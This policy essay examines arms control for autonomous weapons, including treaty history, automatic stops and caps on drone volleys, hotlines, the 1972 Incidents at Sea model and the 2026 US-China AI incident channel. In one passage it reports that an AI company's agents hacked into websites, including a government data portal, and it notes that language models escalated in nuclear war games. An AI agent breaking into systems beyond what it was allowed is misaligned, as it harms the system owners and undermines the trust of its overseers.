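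Chemical weapons could therefore still be banned after armies had deployed them. But the full ban came 78 years after the gas attack at Ypres, and gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War alone. By the time of the ban, the major powers no longer thought gas very useful, and inspectors could watch workers destroy the shells. Inspectors have no comparable way to confirm that a state has deleted a piece of software.

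Diplomats can negotiate binding rules quickly. In December 2002 the parties to the Geneva convention gave their experts a mandate to negotiate on unexploded shells and bombs left behind after wars. No major power was determined to prevent an agreement, so the parties adopted a binding protocol within a year, in November 2003, under the same consensus rule. The protocol entered into force in 2006, once enough states had ratified it.

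### Existing law and the dispute among powers

Russia argues that states need no new treaty because international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. That premise is uncontroversial. Even without a new treaty, an army using autonomous weapons must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

But general rules leave many questions unanswered. Anews notes that the person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, so it is hard to judge beforehand whether the harm will be disproportionate. The ICRC told the September meeting that the experts had restated general principles but had not turned them into the operational guidance that developers and users need. Austria feared that each government would otherwise interpret the rules in its own way.

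Humanitarian law also has little to do with stability. A clash between two drone swarms at sea could lead to a war without breaking any rule that protects civilians. The new mandate concentrates on applying humanitarian law, so even a successful protocol could do little to reduce the danger of escalation at machine speed.

A rule about human responsibility may last longer than one about a device, as the two gas agreements suggest. Such rules often last partly because they are vague. A draft of the experts' report required "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). That phrase will still make sense in 2040, but a government might claim that an officer who spends 45 seconds on each target satisfies it. Drafters could reduce this problem by combining a lasting duty with technical guidance that experts revise every year or two.

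The most convincing objection to the lag argument is that the powers would disagree however fast AI developed. Russia said in 2018 that existing law was sufficient, and told the September 2026 meeting that its position was unchanged, although AI had been transformed in between. The American votes changed after a new administration took office in 2025, which fits a political explanation better than a technical one. Around 100 countries now support binding rules, up from the 26 that wanted a complete ban in 2018, but the same three countries remain opposed. Russia would presumably still object even if AI stopped improving. Judging by the 2003 protocol, states could write a text within a year if Russia and the United States agreed.

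Rapid technological progress is still part of the reason rules lag. The United States said that states had struggled to describe autonomous weapons partly because the technology kept advancing. Rapid progress can also deepen the disagreement between states, since a government that expects to lead in a valuable technology gives up more by accepting limits. Still, the pace of technology explains why delay is harmful better than it explains why delay happens.

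Supporters could also stop waiting for consensus. By August more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 are just over half of the convention's 128 parties, and under Article 8 a majority can call a conference on a new protocol, though the conference would probably still have to adopt its text by consensus. The UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote instead, as it did in 2013 with the arms trade treaty, within a week of Iran, North Korea and Syria blocking it at a UN conference.

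Singapore warned in September that a binding treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with the most capable autonomous weapons stayed out. Earlier treaties offer evidence for and against this view. Groups of willing states made treaties outside the Geneva convention to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and members destroyed millions of these weapons. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and several European states have recently left the mine ban because they feel threatened by Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could protect civilians wherever its members fight, and might make these weapons less acceptable elsewhere. It would do much less to slow an encounter between American and Chinese drones, because it would bind neither country.

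## Measures that give decision-makers more time

Navies can slow down an encounter between their drones without a treaty. A state can limit what its own weapons do, and rivals that refuse to give up any weapon can still agree on hotlines and on rules for meeting at sea. When judging such a measure, it helps to ask which delay or error it addresses, whether one state can adopt it alone, whether other states can check it, and whether commanders would keep to it in a war.

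Diplomats call many of these arrangements confidence-building measures. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Horowitz and Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes them as steps to build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict, generally through openness, notification and monitoring. A state can take some of these steps by itself.

### Limits inside a force

Horowitz and Scharre explain why machines need limits that officers may not need. Rival forces often meet in disputed places such as the South China Sea, and a government can tell its officers to defend its claims there without starting a war. An officer can balance those two aims when something unexpected happens. An autonomous vehicle follows its programming even when it no longer suits the situation, and its commander cannot foresee every case. Since they wrote, language models have become able to follow such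 a broad order, but small drones mostly run simpler software, and the models in Payne's nuclear games often escalated.

A commander can limit where a weapon may attack, for how long, and how many times before someone must approve further attacks. In the earlier example of a drone fight, side A sent a growing volley every 30 seconds, starting with 10 drones, and had launched more than 320 after five minutes. If A's software could launch only 30 without fresh approval, it would reach that limit with the third volley, after one minute. An officer would then have to decide whether to release more. The cap works even if the software doesn't detect that anything is wrong, so it also protects against errors nobody foresaw.

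An automatic stop ends attacks when conditions no longer match those the commander had in mind, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp price swing. The trigger might be a lost link to headquarters, conflicting position data or a kind of vessel that was missing from the training data. A drone that shut down completely would be easy to capture, so a better design would stop attacking but continue to move away and protect itself. Automatic stops can miss errors that look like normal conditions. In 2003, a false missile track led a Patriot battery to shoot down an American F/A-18. That track might not have triggered a stop, because it looked like the kind of target Patriot was built to hit.

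A state can also let software defend a force but not retaliate. A ship's guns could fire automatically at an incoming missile, while a person would have to approve any shot at the ship that launched it. Automatic containment of an intruder in a computer network follows the same principle. Shooting down a missile kills nobody on the other side, so it gives the rival's software little to answer. It also gives the commander time for as long as the interceptors last:

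*time gained = interceptors ÷ (interceptors used per missile × missiles arriving per minute)*

If a ship has 50 interceptors, fires two at each incoming missile and faces five missiles a minute, its captain has five minutes before the interceptors run out. If one missile in ten got through, two or three would hit the ship in that time. The captain would want to destroy the launcher, and might ask for software that could do so automatically.

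Officers can use the extra time only if they can communicate with their weapons. Several independent links, such as satellite, direct radio and a relay aircraft, make it less likely that jamming or a breakdown will cut off contact, or that headquarters will mistake a broken radio for the start of an attack. A rival has some interest in leaving these links alone, because drones that cannot receive an order to stop will keep following their last instructions. But if the same link carries targeting data, the rival will probably jam it in a war.

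Waiting is easiest for a leader whose forces can survive a first strike. Shelters, spare runways and scattered stocks of munitions can help conventional forces survive, as hidden submarines do for nuclear forces. In the earlier first-strike example, if shelters and dispersal cut the loss from being struck to 75 from 100, the threshold for attacking rises to 80 per cent from 60. Commanders would keep this protection in a war because it also helps them fight. But it takes years to build, and a force that disperses during a crisis can look as if it is preparing to attack.

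AI might strengthen some second-strike forces. Horowitz suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that uncrewed aircraft or submarines able to stay deployed for months could make a country with few nuclear weapons more confident that it could retaliate. But he thinks most governments would avoid such vehicles if they feared losing control of them.

### Arrangements between rivals

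During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the next year. On 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in the Mediterranean, President Johnson used the link to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft heading there were going to help the ship. A hotline can correct a false belief about intentions. It needs two willing governments, but each can check that it works by sending test messages.

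Notification is meant to keep states from mistaking a test or launch for an attack. For example, a navy might tell its neighbours when and where it will test a drone swarm. The notice has to reach the people on watch. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message did not get to the Russian radar crews, who raised an alarm. With automated defences, someone would also have to enter the notice into the software.

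Marking a vehicle would tell others that it has no crew or is operating autonomously. Ships already show two red lights at night, one above the other, to signal that they cannot manoeuvre normally and that others should keep clear. A comparable signal on a drone boat would warn other captains not to expect human judgement, and would show after a collision that nobody had been on board. A navy could put such lights on its own boats without waiting for an agreement. But a rival could not check whether a boat marked as remotely controlled really was, and in wartime a navy would switch the lights off to avoid giving away its boats' positions.

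No-go areas for drones give decision-makers more time by keeping a rival's drones farther away. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 5 kilometres in 100 seconds and 100 kilometres in about 33 minutes. Radar can show whether a rival's drones have entered an area, so nobody needs to inspect their software. No-go areas are politically difficult because a government that keeps its drones out of disputed waters may seem to be giving up its claim to them. Such areas can also collapse when relations worsen. A 2018 military agreement between North and South Korea created no-fly zones along their border. After a North Korean satellite launch in November 2023, South Korea suspended the no-fly zones and North Korea abandoned the whole agreement.

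### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft often harassed each other at close range. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 to make such encounters safer. The agreement does not limit the size of either navy or keep ships out of any part of the high seas.

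The agreement requires captains to follow the international rules for preventing collisions, use agreed signals and stay clear of the other side's formations. They must not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other navy's ships. Pilots may not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Each side gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident, the two sides exchange information through their naval attachés, and officers meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

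Neither side needed inspectors to check compliance with the agreement, because each could see where the other's guns were pointing. Both sides could also comply easily, since no captain wanted an accidental collision. The agreement did not prevent deliberate collisions, such as those in February 1988, when Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea during a dispute over the right to pass through Soviet territorial waters.

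Much of this could apply to drones, including the collision rules, the signals, the notices and the annual review. But programmers would have to turn phrases that a captain understands into exact instructions. A captain can usually tell a taunt from an attack, but software might need a rule such as "do not approach within 500 metres at more than 15 metres a second", and it might treat a rival that broke the rule as an attacker. A navy can correct one captain with a reprimand, whereas a software update can correct a fault in every drone at once. An update could also introduce a new fault after years of safe encounters.

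Horowitz and Scharre have proposed adapting the 1972 model. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement as a forum for sharing information about deployments of military systems that use machine learning. It could build on the talks about maritime incidents that China and the United States already hold. The forum could make an accident easier to recognise as one, though it would not slow a fight that had started. In *Army of None*, Scharre suggests a more direct rule, under which autonomous weapons would not fire first and could return fire only in a limited and proportionate way.

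Most of the measures that a state can adopt alone are hard for others to check, while the agreements between states mostly cover behaviour that others can see:

| Measure | Can one state adopt it alone? | Can others check it? | Would it last in a war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and number | Yes | Partly, by watching | Commanders would loosen them |
| Automatic stops | Yes | Hardly | Commanders would switch many off |
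| Defence without retaliation | Yes | Only after an attack | Until interceptors ran short |
| Protected communications | Yes | Partly | Yes, but under attack |
| Forces that can absorb a blow | Yes | Mostly, from satellite images | Yes |
| Hotline | No | Yes, with test messages | If both sides wanted to limit the war |
| Notification | Yes | Yes, afterwards | Rarely |
| Marking | Yes | The mark, but not its truth | No |
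| No-go area | Only for its own drones | Yes, with radar | Probably not |
| Incidents agreement | No | Visible behaviour only | Mostly not |

A stop that nobody else knows about can prevent a shot, but it does not reassure a rival, so the rival may keep its own weapons ready to fire at once.

### The US-China channel

During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, he and Trump agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that describes the channel in the same words. The Trump administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence", or SI.

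Neither government has published much about the channel's scope. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries would use it to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

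These descriptions apply at least as well to an AI agent that breaks into another country's computers as to a collision between drones. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, also quoted in The Straits Times, said it was unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A channel for AI incidents could help, provided the government making the call knew which AI systems its country's companies were running.

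Separate talks may cover military accidents. In September the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, and a working group on it met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. From 18 to 20 November officers met in Shanghai to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. This forum is the two countries' closest equivalent to the annual reviews under the 1972 agreement, and it would be a sensible place to add rules for drones. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the AI channel was working or that anyone had signed the memorandum.

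Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must remain with people, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. The understanding also seems to leave out small clashes, such as an accidental exchange of fire between two drone boats. Under it, an officer could also approve an operation and then leave every later shot to software.

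### When two drone boats collide

In a hypothetical example, navies A and B patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats that carry small attack drones. Each navy's software treats a physical impact as an attack and responds within 30 seconds with twice as many drones as it has just faced. One night, two boats collide in fog while interference has cut both groups off from their headquarters.

| Time after the collision | Without the measures | With the measures |
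|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | A launches 1 drone | Both groups detect the lost links, hold fire and move apart |
| 1 minute | B launches 2 | No launches |
| 1.5 to 2.5 minutes | A launches 4, B 8 and A 16 | The boats are several hundred metres apart |
| 3 minutes | B launches 32, and some hit a supply ship, killing 12 of A's sailors | No launches |
| 20 minutes | The links return, and each headquarters sees its own losses but not the cause | The links return, and each headquarters sees a damaged boat |

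The right-hand column applies only if both stops work. If a programming error makes A's software report that the damaged link is fine, A launches its one drone. If B's software may only defend, it shoots that drone down and does not counterattack. A has no new attack to answer, so the exchange ends.

If B's software is allowed to retaliate but each side can launch at most four attack drones, A launches 1, B launches 2, A launches its last 3 and B launches its last 2. The total is 8 drones instead of 63, and the last launch comes two minutes after the collision. Restricting the drones to within a kilometre of the boats could also have protected the supply ship, if it was further away than that.

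The no-go area is the only arrangement between the two states that could have helped in those three minutes, because it might have kept the boats from meeting. The others become useful once the links return. Marks on the wreck confirm that the boat had no crew. Officers can call their counterparts and send the boat's recorded track, which the other navy can compare with its own radar data. If the software has already killed 12 people, resolving the incident with a call is much harder, because A's government has to explain to the public why it believes B.

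In March 2023, American officials said that a Russian fighter had struck the propeller of a Reaper drone over the Black Sea, forcing them to bring it down in the water. Russia denied hitting the drone. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. The delay did no harm, because no program was set to respond automatically. Hotlines therefore depend on stops and limits on automated responses to keep a situation from escalating until people can talk.

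### Exploited stops, hidden software and unanswered calls

An enemy that learns what triggers a stop can trigger it on purpose. If B knew that A's drones held fire whenever they lost their link, it could jam the link and then attack. Laird's worry that autonomous weapons might exploit an enemy's pause also applies here. A navy can make such attacks harder by keeping the triggers secret, varying them between units and letting stopped drones defend themselves.

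The stop may also be worth having even if it leads to some losses. Suppose that in peacetime an enemy exploits it in one incident out of five and destroys drones worth 10 each time. The average loss is then 2 per incident. If the stop also removes a 1 per cent chance per incident of a war with losses of 10,000, it prevents an average loss of 100. Once war has begun, most of that benefit disappears, while the losses from the stop continue and probably rise. Commanders would then have good reason to switch it off, unless it could still keep a limited war from growing.

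Horowitz and Scharre write in their CNAS paper that earlier attempts to control weapons frequently collapsed under the demands of war, even when both sides wanted restraint. Stops and limits are therefore better at preventing a war that nobody wants than at restraining one that has begun.

Inspection is harder, and it matters most for promises about software. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast verifying limits on AI with verifying a nuclear treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked alike from the outside, so inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers can examine some of what happens inside a model, but not well enough to give evidence that experts on both sides would accept.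 According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, lying is also easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

State A can learn something about rival state B's drones by watching them. If the drones held fire in 50 separate encounters, A could be about 95 per cent confident that they fire in fewer than 6 per cent of encounters of that kind. But if none of the 50 involved a collision, A would learn little about how the drones respond to one, and B could change the software the next day. Governments can avoid part of this problem through agreements about distance, numbers and location, which radar can check. Even good verification does not guarantee that an agreement will last. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

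A simpler weakness of hotlines is that the other side may not answer. A government that refuses calls to show displeasure is most likely to do so when they are most needed. China suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between defence ministers. The countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023, but contacts remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report.

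An answer given over a military hotline may also be wrong. In February 2018 several hundred fighters, including Russian mercenaries, attacked a base in Syria where American troops were stationed. When American officers called on a line set up to avoid accidental clashes, the Russian military said the attackers were not its forces. American aircraft then killed many of the attackers. The call helped both governments avoid treating the fight as a battle between their armies, although it did not stop the fighting.

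A written message can be useful even if nobody replies. After a collision between drones, a navy could send the time, the position and a statement that its weapons have stopped firing. The other navy could check that statement against its radar within minutes, even if its political leaders had forbidden it to answer.
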